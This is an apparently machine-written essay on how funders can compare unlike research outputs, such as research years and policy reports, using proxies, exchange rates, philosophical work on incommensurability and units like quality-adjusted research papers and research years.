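# Comparing different kinds of research output without a common scale of value or existential risk

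## Research outputs, proxy quantities and the units they are counted in

Research evaluation means judging what research has achieved or will probably achieve, usually so that a funder can decide what to pay for. Most evaluations rely on counting research outputs. An output is anything a project produces that an evaluator can count, such as a paper, a report, a dataset or a year of skilled work. Counting works fairly well for comparing projects of the same kind. Comparison is harder when a funder has one budget and several kinds of applicant, because the applicants count different things.

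Organisations that work on AI governance and safety report their outputs in different units. IAPS's *2025 Year in Review* (2025), the annual letter of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists 8 major reports, over 40 media features and a class of 29 fellows. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 74 participants in a three-month fellowship, a research team that grew from 11 people to 17, and many publications. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, from the AI safety training programme MATS, lists 446 fellows, more than 150 papers, more than 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37 over four years. A donor choosing between these organisations could not tell from the figures alone whether eight major reports are worth more than 150 papers.

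### Why evaluators count outputs at all

The effects of research that evaluators care about come late and are hard to trace. New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (2017) sets out the usual chain, in which inputs such as people and funding go into activities, and activities yield outputs such as publications and trained students. Outputs lead to outcomes, such as the use of knowledge by government or industry, and then to impacts, which are increases in productivity and wellbeing. Jaffe (2015), in *A Framework for Evaluating the Beneficial Impacts of Publicly Funded Research*, cites evidence that public research takes on the order of decades, on average, to show up in economic productivity. A paper, by contrast, can be counted in the year it is published.

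Jaffe's example of a useful intermediate step is a firm licensing a research result. Consumers gain only when a product reaches them, but a signed licence makes that more likely, so an evaluator can reasonably treat it as a sign of later benefit. A proxy quantity is a countable amount of this sort, which stands in for a final good that one cares about but cannot observe directly. A woman of forty who counts her daily steps because she cannot see her health at eighty is using a proxy quantity, and so is a doctor who tracks an AIDS patient's viral load or CD4 count (a count of the immune cells that HIV destroys). *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) notes that both medical readings are available well before anyone can measure deaths.

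Online platforms have unusually good evidence on how well proxies work, because they run thousands of experiments a year and can let a few of them run long. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) pools the knowledge of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. In its standard problem, a company changes its ranking algorithm and wants to know the effect on daily users in six months, but has only seven days of data on clicks, likes and return visits. One simple method estimates the long-run effect as the short-run effect on a metric, multiplied by a conversion factor if necessary.

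This usually works. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. But when Facebook removed some of the quality terms from its ranking formula for a random group of users, those users were more active after one month and less active after two years. The experts thought such reversals were rare in general but more common where a change affects the quality of content, which is a concern if the proxy is a count of papers. Facebook could detect the reversal by waiting two years, but few research funders can run such a comparison at all.

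Proxies can also distort the judgement of the people who use them. In *Preferences for Proxy Attributes*, Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues (1987) had subjects weigh pollution-control policies twice, first by their cost and the amount of illness pollution would cause, then with emissions replacing illness as an indirect measure of it. Nearly everyone gave emissions more weight than expected utility theory (the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty) would allow, and in a simulated policy decision this error led to substantially worse results. In the model that best fitted the answers, people start from a general sense of how important each objective is, without working out how much of one they would give up for a given amount of another. A grant committee that discusses how much "policy reports matter" risks overweighting reports in the same way.

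Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, ask that a measure be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. A count of policy reports is operational and easy to understand, but hardly direct. Whitworth and Wells (2007), in *Assessing outcomes of health and medical research*, complain that evaluations often measure what can be measured instead of what should be. Jaffe warns that policymakers can then begin to treat the indicator as the objective and push it up even where it is no longer connected to any benefit.

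### Existential risk and the basis point

For some funders, the final good is a very remote one, the reduction of existential risk. Existential risk is the probability of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects, though definitions vary somewhat. *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off* (2021), a question put to the effective altruism movement (people who use evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good), includes in its definition any catastrophe that would permanently keep the value of Earth-originating intelligent life below half of what it could otherwise have been.

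Projects can shift this probability only slightly, so people state the shift in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. The 2021 question uses figures from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the existential risk from climate change this century at about 1 in 1,000, or ten basis points, and the risk from asteroids at about 1 in 1,000,000. On those figures, a programme that eliminated the asteroid risk would lower the probability by one hundredth of a basis point.

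A reduction in existential risk measured in basis points also has to name the period. *Thresholds 1: What does good look like for longtermism* collects estimates of what a basis point is worth. Most of the people who gave them seem to have meant a basis point off the risk this century, but one meant a basis point off the yearly risk, which could add up to nearly a hundred times as much if the reduction lasted for a century.

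Nobody can observe a basis point of existential risk. If no catastrophe happens, the world looks the same whether the risk was 16% or 17%. Nobody can run a trial either, because it would take several copies of the world with a different strategy in each, as Nuño Sempere, a researcher who has written a series of posts on estimating value, points out in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*. A funder who cares about existential risk therefore depends on proxies such as research years and policy reports even more than a health ministry does, and never gets the equivalent of Facebook's two-year result.

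### Sempere's five steps

Sempere (2022) complained that donors who want to affect the long-run future choose between organisations by status, personal networks or expert opinion, because nobody has built anything better. *Five steps for quantifying speculative interventions* proposed an alternative.

1. Create narrow units, each made for one type of project. A quality-adjusted paper is a narrow unit. So is the micro-covid, a one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid-19.
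2. Evaluate projects in their narrow units, with explicit bounds on the uncertainty.
3. Create more general units, and the conversion factors that lead to them from the narrow ones.
4. Resolve, or at least put numbers on, the large questions that block further conversion, such as how much an animal's suffering counts beside a human's, or how heavily to discount the future.
5. Scale the whole thing up, with more researchers, crowds of forecasters, or software.

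Much depends on whether the chosen unit is additive, meaning that twice as much of it is twice as good. Litres of petrol are additive for a driver with a long journey ahead, and expected malaria deaths averted, one of Sempere's examples, are additive for a health charity. Exam marks are not additive, since a pupil who scores 80 has not learnt twice as much as one who scores 40. The h-index is not additive either. It is the largest number h such that h papers in a body of work have at least h citations each. If two bodies of work each have an h-index of 37 and share no papers, their combined h-index can be anywhere from 37 to 74, depending on how the citations are distributed.

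If a unit is additive, a funder can add up everything an organisation produced and divide the total by what it spent. Non-additive units only let the funder rank organisations or notice that one has improved. Sempere prefers additive units where he can get them, but acknowledges that non-additive ones are much easier to create.

Step 3 compares different kinds of output using an exchange rate, or conversion factor, which is the number of units of one output worth as much as one unit of another. Sempere gives two exchange rates that people already use. The IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, treats a tonne of methane as equivalent to thirty tonnes of carbon dioxide over a hundred years. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, values saving the life of a child under five 117 times as much as doubling one person's consumption for a year. The methane figure comes mostly from physics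 and GiveWell's mostly from judgements about what matters. An exchange rate between research outputs would need some idea of both what a report brings about and how much that is worth.

With enough exchange rates, one can express every option in a single quantity, which is then a common scale. Prices are a common scale for groceries, and carbon dioxide equivalents are one for greenhouse gases. In a study that GovAI summarises, Luca Righetti estimated that if AI systems helped many more science graduates to make pathogens as complex as influenza and to plan attacks with them, the yearly probability of an epidemic from a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. He converted this rise into 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, and then into about $100 billion. Dividing these figures gives the implied exchange rates, roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic and roughly $8 million per death.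 A reader can therefore accept the estimate of deaths but dispute the dollar value assigned to each one.

Two items can also be compared without a unit, by their relative value, which is the ratio of one's value to the other's. A child who is just willing to swap two plums for a peach values a peach at two plums, whatever a plum is worth. Sempere suggests building a scale for papers this way when other methods fail, by choosing a paper from about the middle of the group, calling it "1 quality adjusted paper", and judging the rest against it. He calls the result rudimentary but thinks it might still identify the most valuable authors better than the h-index does.

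### How much, and how good

Estimates become more uncertain the further they are converted from their original units. In Sempere's example, people might be very sure how many tonnes of a greenhouse gas they emitted, less sure how many tonnes of carbon dioxide that equals, and very unsure how many years of healthy life it destroys. He separates uncertainty about how much of X a project yields, where X might be malaria deaths prevented or percentage points of existential risk removed, from uncertainty about how good X is compared with other things. He would record the first in the narrow units and the second in the conversion factors.

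How many outputs an organisation produced and how much each is worth are separate questions, and uncertainty about them has different remedies. IAPS presumably knows exactly how many major reports it published in 2025, but a donor could not learn from further counting how many research years one of those reports is worth. Comparing unlike outputs is almost entirely a problem of worth, so it would remain even if every organisation kept perfect records.

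Sempere argues that the numbers need not be good, only better than whatever people would have used instead. Jaffe is more pessimistic about combining different impacts of research. He holds that they are "fundamentally non-commensurable", so no single composite figure would be useful for decisions, and he proposes eleven separate dimensions, from new products and reduced pollution to New Zealand's international reputation. He allows that economists have methods for valuing health or clean rivers in dollars, but says the results are sensitive to the method and some impacts would still be left out. This seems a fair objection to publishing a single index, but it is less help to a funder who must weigh all eleven dimensions to decide how to spend one budget.

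Whatever the unit, an evaluator must also decide how much to credit to the project. Counterfactual value is the difference between what happens with a project and what would have happened without it. Jaffe compares this to a drug trial, where knowing how many patients recovered is no use without knowing how many recover without the drug. For research, the comparison is often unclear even in principle. Suppose a second ministry would have paid for a project if the first had declined. The first ministry's money then looks unnecessary, but if both ministries reason this way, neither pays and the result is lost.

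### A worked example

The three programmes below are invented, with round numbers, and each costs the same.

| Programme | Cost | Research years | Policy reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | 30 | 2 |
| B | $1 million | 10 | 12 |
| C | $1 million | 24 | 1 |

Assume that the programmes produce nothing else of value and that the counts are exact and counterfactual, so that, for example, nobody would have done programme A's thirty research years without the money. Since the programmes cost the same, the one that produces the most value also produces the most value per dollar.

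The assumption that does most of the work is that both units are additive. If one research year is worth *a* and one policy report is worth *b*, a programme with *R* research years and *P* reports is worth

*V* = *aR* + *bP*.

This formula is stricter than the additive value functions that decision analysts commonly use. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (Dyer and Smith, 2022) discusses a study in which project teams agreed on the shape of a value curve for each quantity, and analysts then weighted and added the curves. Some curves were straight, but others bent, so a tenth unit could be worth less than the first. An additive unit allows only a straight line, so the twelfth report in programme B has to be worth as much as the first, even if the same few officials receive all twelve.

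The formula also rules out any interaction between the columns. One more report must add the same value to a programme with 10 research years as to one with 30. This might well be wrong for real programmes, where policy reports may be worth little without research behind them. Decision analysis has a related condition called mutual preferential independence, which means roughly that the rate at which one would trade some quantities against each other does not depend on how much there is of the others. Research years also differ from one another, so some evaluators weight each year by who does the work and on what, and count in quality-adjusted research years.

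Even granting all this, the table is not enough to choose between A and B. A has more research years and B has more reports, and they tie at some exchange rate between research years and reports.

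## Why a ranking across units needs a comparison of value

Let *r* be the value of one policy report in research years, which is *b*/*a* in the formula above. Programme A is then worth 30 + 2*r* research years and programme B is worth 10 + 12*r*. B is better when 10 + 12*r* > 30 + 2*r*, which simplifies to *r* > 2. The break-even rate of 2 is A's 20 extra research years divided by B's 10 extra reports.

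| Value of one report, *r* | A: 30 + 2*r* | B: 10 + 12*r* | C: 24 + *r* | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 22 | 25 | A |
| 2 | 34 | 34 | 26 | A and B tie |
| 3 | 36 | 46 | 27 | B |

C never comes first, because it has less of both outputs than A (a case of dominance, which needs no exchange rate). The counts alone do not determine the order of A and B, because two funders who agree on every count but set *r* at 1 and at 3 would rank them in opposite orders. A funder also needs to judge whether *r* is above or below 2, which is a question about value. If an audit found that A had really produced 31 research years, the break-even rate would move to 2.1, but the funder would be no closer to knowing whether a report is worth that much.

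Changing the unit does not help either. Suppose every report has 50 pages, so that A has 100 pages and B has 600. If a report is worth *r* research years, a page is worth *r*/50, and A's pages are worth 100 × *r*/50 = 2*r*, as before. The break-even rate of 2 research years per report becomes 0.04 research years per page.

The recount matters only if someone adds the columns without weighting them. Years plus reports gives A 32 and B 22, so A leads. Years plus pages gives A 130 and B 610, so B leads. Adding reports sets *r* to 1 and adding pages sets it to 50, though nobody chose either number for a reason. Scaling each column by its highest entry, which looks more neutral, makes 12 reports worth as much as 30 research years and so sets *r* to 2.5. If a fourth programme had produced 40 reports and few research years, the same rule would have set *r* to 0.75 and put A ahead of B, although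 neither A nor B had changed.

If the reports differed in length, counting pages would change more than the unit, because longer reports would get more credit. Giving them more credit might be right, but it would reflect a view about what makes reports valuable.

### Where an exchange rate comes from

Decision analysts have a standard account of what determines a rate like *r*, which goes back to Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Fischer and colleagues discuss the textbook at the start of their paper on emissions and illness. Decision analysts call a proxy quantity a proxy attribute, and it matters only through the outcomes it makes more likely.

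Write *x* for a possible outcome, *u*(*x*) for its value, and Pr(*x* | *R*, *P*) for its probability given *R* research years and *P* reports. The expected value of a programme is then

*U*(*R*, *P*) = Σ Pr(*x* | *R*, *P*) · *u*(*x*),

summed over all the outcomes, and the exchange rate is

*r* = (∂*U*/∂*P*) / (∂*U*/∂*R*).

*r* is the expected value of one more report divided by the expected value of one more research year. Fischer's subjects failed by this standard, because a tonne of emissions deserves only as much weight as the illness it is expected to cause.

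Suppose one more report raises the chance that a government adopts some useful rule by 0.6 percentage points, and one more research year raises the chance of the same rule by 0.2 points. Then *r* = 3 and B wins. The funder does not need to know how much the rule is worth, because its value cancels. But suppose the research year instead adds 0.2 points to the chance of a new technical method, and the method is worth twice as much as the rule. Then *r* = 0.6/(0.2 × 2) = 1.5, and A wins by 33 to 28. Two people can therefore disagree about *r* because they disagree about what reports bring about or about how good those results are.

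The ratio can vary with the quantities of each output. A single *r* works for the whole comparison only because the worked example assumes additive units. Without that assumption, the funder would have to compare *U*(30, 2) with *U*(10, 12) directly.

Even a better proxy needs a rate for converting it into other units. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* distinguishes natural, proxy and constructed attributes. A committee dissatisfied with counting reports might construct an attribute, such as a score from 0 to 5 for policy influence, but it would still have to decide how many research years a point of influence is worth.

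### Better in what respect

So far, "worth" has been used without saying in what respect. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that a claim of the form "x is better than y" is incomplete until one adds the respect in which x is better. A stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but it cannot simply be greater. Chalk and cheese, though proverbially incomparable, are easy to compare with respect to taste. Chang calls this respect the "covering consideration", or the "covering value" when it is a value.

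Programme A is probably better than B for training new researchers, since people learn more in thirty years of skilled work than in ten. B may well be better for informing the legislation that a parliament will debate next year. The two claims are compatible, and each has its own exchange rate. A report might be worth a fifth of a research year for training and eight research years for legislation. People who agree about everything else can therefore argue for a long time over whether *r* exceeds 2 because they have different covering values in mind.

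Some philosophers think a bare heading such as "value" is enough to rank things by, so that human life, for example, simply ranks above the pleasure of a good meal. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, compares this to a set of books in heaven that list the values in order of importance. Her counterexample is an emergency-room doctor who could save lives efficiently for 20 hours a day but works 16 and spends some of the remaining time on fine meals. A balance of several things matters in this choice, so the doctor has made no mistake about the value of life. A funder who holds that policy work simply matters more than basic research is assuming the same kind of fixed ranking.

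The covering value must also apply to the things being compared. The number four and a dream cannot be ranked by tastiness, because neither has a taste. Chang calls such pairs noncomparable rather than incomparable. Clarity of prose applies to policy reports but hardly at all to years of labour, so a committee could not rank A and B by clarity. It might still be able to rank them by another value.

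The funder also doesn't have to rank research in general against policy work in general. Chang imagines God trying to establish whether happiness contributes more to a good life than the pleasures of taste. He has to consider every instance of each, in every possible circumstance, and then combine the results by some function that nobody knows how to specify. Even if the two values were incomparable in the abstract, many particular instances could still be compared. The happiness of achieving a lifelong goal presumably contributes more than the pleasure of a lukewarm coffee. Similarly, a report that led to a good law might be clearly more valuable than a wasted year of research, whether or not reports and research years can be compared in general.

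### Having no common unit

Research years and policy reports may have no common unit, but it does not follow that A and B cannot be ranked. Chang calls two items incommensurable if no cardinal unit can represent the value of both, and incomparable if no relation such as better, worse or equally good holds between them. Incomparable items are always incommensurable, since a shared unit would yield a comparison, but incommensurable items can often be compared.

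The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek geometry. The Pythagoreans, who recognised only whole numbers and their ratios, found that no such ratio could express the diagonal of a square in terms of its side, but the diagonal is still longer. Chang's modern example is a choice between spending a bonus on a new car and giving it to Oxfam. Even if no unit measures the value of both, the gift may still be morally better.

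However, usage varies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* applies "incommensurable" to pairs in which neither item is better and the two are not equally good. Readers therefore need to check which sense an author means by calling the benefits of research incommensurable. Jaffe used "non-commensurable" to argue against a composite index of research impacts. The lack of a common unit is enough to support that argument, but it would not show that a funder cannot judge one programme better than another.

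Chang describes two ways of comparing without a precise unit. One simply orders the items first, second and third. The other, which she takes from Derek Parfit, uses an imprecise unit, perhaps a rough range of cardinal values. Parfit thought that one could compare two poets more precisely than a poet and a historian. A committee might similarly hold that B is better than A by between 5 and 40 research years, and refuse to narrow that range.

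An ordering is enough to choose between A and B because they cost the same. It would be much less useful if B cost $1.3 million, because the funder would have to decide whether B's advantage justified another $300,000, and the ordering does not show how large that advantage is. The funder also cannot add up an ordering, so knowing that B is better than C does not show that B is better than two programmes like C.

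Chang also reports the argument that without a common unit there is no rate of substitution between values, and so no general principle of maximising. She holds that incommensurability undermines expected utility theory and cost-benefit analysis, leaving them at best as "crude heuristics". This would count against the formula for *r* given above only when the outputs serve different final goods, such as the useful rule and the technical method, and nothing measures both. If a funder's sole covering value is the probability of existential catastrophe, that probability is already a cardinal unit for both research years and reports, however poorly anyone can estimate it.

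Even then, if a funder could rank every possible mix of research years and reports, consistently and without jumps, some number of extra research years would exactly make up for each lost report, and that number is an exchange rate. So a funder who ranks but denies that there is any rate must have either jumps or gaps in the ranking. A jump occurs where any amount of one value, however small, beats any amount of another. Someone who valued reports this way would rank B above A without any finite *r*. Few research funders can believe that one more report outweighs any number of research years, so gaps are much more plausible.

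### When neither programme seems better

Joseph Raz's example of a gap is a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were equally good, a slightly better legal career would have to be better than the musical one, and it isn't obviously so. Chang calls this the small-improvement argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, R. Duncan Luce published a version for preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, who co-wrote the textbook on proxies.

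Suppose a committee compares A and B with respect to how much they will improve public decisions. The argument runs as follows.

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+, which has 31 research years and 2 reports, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good, since anything better than A would then be better than B.

If *r* has a single definite value, the three premises cannot all be true. Premise 1 requires *r* = 2, but then A+ is worth 35 and B is worth 34, so premise 3 is false. A committee that accepts all three premises is therefore not applying the formula.

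Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, sorts the usual accounts of cases like the committee's into three. Epistemicists think that one programme is better or the two are equal, but that people can't tell which. Incomparabilists think it is false that either is better and false that they are equal. Semantic indeterminists think that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, and that the two programmes are a borderline case. All three groups assume that better, worse and equally good are the only ways two things can compare. Chang rejects this assumption and proposes a fourth relation, parity. Two items are on a par if they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal.

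She argues that such items are comparable by using a chain of small differences. To show that Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart in creativity, she imagines a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the one before and ending with one who is clearly worse than Mozart. She thinks a small difference in a single respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so if the last sculptor is comparable with Mozart, Michelangelo is too.

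A programme with 10 research years and 2 reports is clearly worse than B, which has 10 research years and 12 reports. Suppose we add research years to the first programme one at a time. After twenty additions it has 30 research years and 2 reports, the same as A. If no single added year can make it incomparable with B, then A is comparable with B.

The chain looks much like the old puzzle in which removing one grain at a time never turns a heap into something else. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, raises this objection, arguing that "is comparable with" is vague and that the reasoning depends on that vagueness. It seems hard to accept the twenty steps while rejecting the parallel argument about heaps. Chang saw this problem and maintained that the predicate is not vague. In a later paper, she also grants that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness, so she argues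 against vagueness separately.

John Broome defends the vagueness view with a similar line-up, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007), an earlier version of the same entry. B stays fixed, and versions of A are arranged by their number of research years. At 10 years B is better, and at some very high number the version of A is better. If *r* is definite, there is exactly one point of equality between them, at 10 + 10*r* research years. Broome argues that if there is instead a zone in which neither is clearly better, it must be a zone of vagueness. His argument relies on the principle that if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. Philosophers have produced many counterexamples to this principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia advises caution about his conclusion.

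For a funder, it probably matters most whether A and B have a definite order that the committee does not know. If they do, a study of what reports bring about might reveal it. If they are instead on a par or incomparable, or if "better" is vague here, more evidence may not help. Committees find it hard to tell these situations apart, but research outcomes are so poorly understood that ignorance is usually a large part of the problem.

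### Splitting the budget instead

Funders can also decline to compare the categories by setting aside one sum for research and another for policy work, and ranking projects only within each. This is a more serious refusal than saying the categories can't be compared, because funders can still spend the money without having to defend a value of *r*. The best-known case is worldview diversification, associated with the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, in which a funder divides its money between several plausible sets of moral and factual beliefs and spends each share according to that set. *Five steps for quantifying speculative interventions* calls Open Philanthropy's division into focus areas "kind of inelegant from an expected utility perspective".

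According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that there is no truth about which of two goods is better overall when comparing them would serve no practical purpose. Ranking all works of art, for example, would be "foolish, boring, and stultifying". Chang replies that people sometimes do need to compare the goods in question. They seem to need to when two categories of applicant compete for a single budget.

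Economists tend to answer that splitting a budget is itself a comparison of value. Suppose a funder with $10 million pays for five programmes like A and five like B, and could have funded any mix of the two. If it moved $1 million from A to B, it would lose 20 research years and gain 10 reports. If it declines because the move would not raise total value, then *r* is at most 2. If it moved $1 million the other way, it would lose 10 reports and gain 20 research years, and declining for the same reason implies that *r* is at least 2. So the funder has acted as if *r* were exactly 2, even if it has never discussed an exchange rate. Its choice of an even split is also rather odd, since at *r* = 2 every other split would have been just as good.

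Real funders run out of good applicants, which weakens the inference. Suppose the next research programme would yield only 25 research years with its 2 reports, and the next policy programme only 8 reports with its 10 research years. Giving up an A for the next policy programme now loses 20 research years and gains 6 reports, so declining implies that *r* is at most 3.3. Giving up a B for the next research programme loses 10 reports and gains 15 research years, so declining implies that *r* is at least 1.5. The split now implies only that *r* is between 1.5 and 3.3. Because that range includes 2, the split is consistent with thinking either A or B better.

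The economists' answer also assumes that the funder can move the money and is trying to maximize total value. If a donor has earmarked half the budget for policy work, we can't infer the funder's view of reports from the split. The answer also fails when the funder is free to move the money but leaves it where it is for some reason other than maximizing total value.

One such reason is fairness. Suppose a foundation's board is split into two camps. One thinks a report is worth half a research year, the other thinks it is worth four, and they agree to control half the money each. The first camp funds programmes like A and the second funds programmes like B. An outsider who infers *r* = 2 attributes to the foundation a rate that nobody on its board accepts.

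One can test for this by changing what money buys. Suppose policy programmes become twice as productive, so that $1 million spent on them now buys 10 research years and 24 reports. A foundation that valued a report at two research years would put everything into policy. But the two camps leave the split at half and half, because each still prefers its own kind of programme. The rate that the outsider infers falls from 2 to 20/22, or about 0.9, though nobody has changed their mind about reports. The inferred rate is therefore not a valuation, since it depends on the applicants' productivity rather than the board's beliefs.

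Judges face a parallel problem when reasons conflict and they cannot rank them. *Incomparable values in adjudication*, a paper from the London School of Economics, proposes that the judge should stop asking which reason is stronger and ask whether each is strong enough for someone to object to a principle permitting the decision. A board could similarly defend an even split by arguing that neither camp could reasonably object to it, without claiming that the last dollar does equal good on both sides.

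A fair split between the camps can still be wasteful. Suppose the first camp turns down a chance to get one more report by giving up one research year, because it thinks a report is worth only half a research year. The second camp gives up three research years to get one more report. If the first camp took its chance and the second passed on its own, the foundation would have the same number of reports and two more research years. Both camps would prefer that, provided they care about what the foundation achieves as a whole. When a fair split leaves room for such bargains, a board that never looks for them gets less than it could by both camps' standards.

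The other reason is that the funder is undecided. It may think that *r* is somewhere between 1 and 4, with nothing to narrow the range, or that A and B are on a par. In either case, its refusal to move money shows only that it did not judge the move an improvement. The small-improvement test distinguishes this from a real valuation. If policy programmes came with 13 reports instead of 12, a funder that valued reports at exactly 2 would switch to them, but an undecided funder might well leave the money where it was.

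Whether an undecided funder can justify a particular split depends on the theory of rational choice. Under what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls optimisation, a justified option must be at least as good as every alternative, so the funder cannot justify any split. Amartya Sen's maximisation requires only that no alternative is better, so many splits are justified. Chang's theory lies between these. It allows either of two options when they are on a par but not when they are incomparable. Hsieh (2007), in *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?*, argues that a choice between incomparable alternatives can be justified even on grounds accepted by people who think justification requires comparison. *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting* discusses how a decision process might supply reasons for health budget choices when independent reasons do not settle them.

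A funder that can't choose between A and B risks ending up worse off over time. It might swap A for a version of B with 11 reports, and the next year swap that for a version of A with 29 research years. Each swap looked permissible, but the funder has lost a research year. Broome's remedy is to treat the first choice as binding. Someone who has picked A over B has also picked it over anything worse than B, and should stay with it unless they now think the original choice was wrong. For a foundation, this means writing down why it chose a split and keeping to it until the reasons change.

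The same problem arises within each share. The camp that values a report at half a research year must still rank its own applicants, some of whom will offer more reports and fewer research years than others. It can do this only because it has a value for *r*.

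## Units that fix the exchange rates in advance

An evaluator can avoid arguing about *r* in every comparison by fixing it once in a unit. If a research year counts as one unit and a policy report as three, programme B comes first with 46 units. This total depends on the choice of *r* = 3, even though it looks like a measurement.

### Quality-adjusted research papers

Sempere made a unit of this kind in 2021, while working at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI). In QURI's *Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners*, he estimated the impact of ten posts that had won prizes on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2017 and 2018. He called the unit a quality-adjusted research paper (QARP) and mostly gave his estimates in thousandths of a QARP (mQARPs).

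| Value | Description | Sempere's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mQARPs | A thoughtful comment | A comment on the details of setting up a charity |
| 1 mQARP | A good blog post | A post on whether one has more influence if advanced AI comes soon or late |
| 10 mQARPs | An excellent blog post | A post arguing that people lack general intelligence while they are not concentrating |
| 100 mQARPs | A fairly valuable paper | *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* |
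| 1 QARP | A particularly valuable paper | *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* |
| 10–100 QARPs | A research agenda | The agenda of the Global Priorities Institute |
| 100–1,000+ QARPs | A foundational popular book | *Superintelligence* |
| 1,000+ QARPs | A foundational research work | Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* |

Any two rows give an exchange rate. An excellent blog post is worth a tenth of a fairly valuable paper, and *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* is worth ten thousand thoughtful comments. Sempere stood by the order of the rows but called the factors of ten between them a work in progress.

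For most of the posts, he described how the post might have had an effect, reached a rough estimate such as "0 to three excellent EA forum posts", and turned it into a range meant as an 80% confidence interval. Sometimes he also built a small probabilistic model. When a result had required several people, he divided the credit equally between them.

His estimate for a review of AI alignment charities by a writer called Larks shows how many judgements this could take. Sempere guessed that the review had moved between $100,000 and $1 million in donations, and gave a third of the credit to Larks and the rest to the donors and the charities. To estimate how much research the money bought, he used Larks's preferred organisation, which had produced 12 papers with $3 million, and valued each paper at 50 to 250 mQARPs. Counting only papers gave a result he thought too low, so he made a second model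 in which the organisation's other work was worth 2 to 20 times as much as its papers. His final estimate for the review was 40 to 800 mQARPs.

The estimates for all ten posts are below, in mQARPs unless marked as dollars. When a post reported on a separate project, Sempere usually tried to value both the post and the project.

| Post | The post itself | The project behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Report on a $100,000 donor lottery | 50 to 250 | 500 to 4,000 |
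| Lessons from a hiring round | 0 to 30 | −70 to −5 |
| Why the charity Cool Earth is over-rated | −5 to 20 | |
| Lessons from an alternative-meat start-up team | 0 to 20 | 0 to 20 |
| Review of AI alignment charities | 40 to 800 | |
| Mental health as a cause | 0 to 100 | |
| Survey of effective altruists' chosen causes | 0 to 20 | |
| Whether companies will keep animal welfare promises | 0 to 100 | |
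| Matched donations on Giving Tuesday | | $130,000 to $230,000 |
| Lessons from a conference in Boston | $0 to $500 | $100 to $350,000 |

The hiring round has a negative value because it took up the time of applicants and staff, and neither of the two job offers led to a successful hire. Sempere left the last two rows in dollars because QARPs did not suit those projects, so even this small collection is not on one scale.

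The scale also sets an implicit exchange rate between causes. Sempere rated each post within its own field and made no adjustment between fields, so a fairly valuable paper on animal welfare counts the same as a fairly valuable paper on AI. He recognized this gap and wrote that, on reflection, a paper on AI alignment might turn out to be worth 20 times as much as one on food security, and that the ratio would depend partly on the reader's moral views. If he continued the work, he expected to give each cause its own scale and let readers supply the conversion factors.

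Sempere described his estimates as "very uncertain (ranging several orders of magnitude)" and one of his intervals as absurdly wide. Forecasters can normally check their guesses against what happens, but he could check a QARP estimate only against other people's intuitions. The estimate for the start-up project is also inconsistent, at 0 to 20 mQARPs in the text and 1 to 50 in the summary table. He still thought the exercise helped with comparisons, and he was willing to say that he preferred the animal welfare post to the start-up post, although he was unsure about both.

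The uncertainty is large enough to affect whether programme A or B wins. When Sempere valued the donor lottery, he assumed that a new hire at a young research organisation produces 10 to 50 mQARPs a month. His figures for the charity review implied only 2 to 15 mQARPs a month for someone at an AI safety organisation, and he was not sure whether the difference was real. Suppose a policy report is as good as a fairly valuable paper, which is worth 100 mQARPs. At the higher rate, a research year is worth 120 to 600 mQARPs, so *r* is at most 0.83 and A wins. At the lower rate, a research year is worth 24 to 180 mQARPs, so *r* is between 0.56 and 4.2 and either programme could win.

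### Quality-adjusted research years

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, commissioned a more elaborate unit in 2023 to help it choose between programmes that bring people into AI safety research. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines a quality-adjusted research year (QARY) as 2,000 hours of work by a research scientist who meets a list of conditions. Work that differs from these conditions counts for more or less.

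| Adjustment | What counts as 1 | Some other values |
|---|---|---|
| Type of researcher | Research scientist | Professor 10, research engineer 0.1, PhD student 0.1 |
| Ability | Average for machine learning researchers | 10 for an unusually productive scientist |
| Relevance of the topic | Adversarial robustness | Trojans 10, power aversion 100, topics of little relevance to AI safety 0 |
| Productivity | Peak of the researcher's career | About 0.5 midway through a PhD |
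| Timing | Work done now | 0.8 for work done next year |
| Staying in AI | Certain to stay | The probability of staying |

Adversarial robustness is the study of making AI models withstand inputs designed to fool them. Trojans are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model. Research on power aversion is meant to stop AI systems from seeking power.

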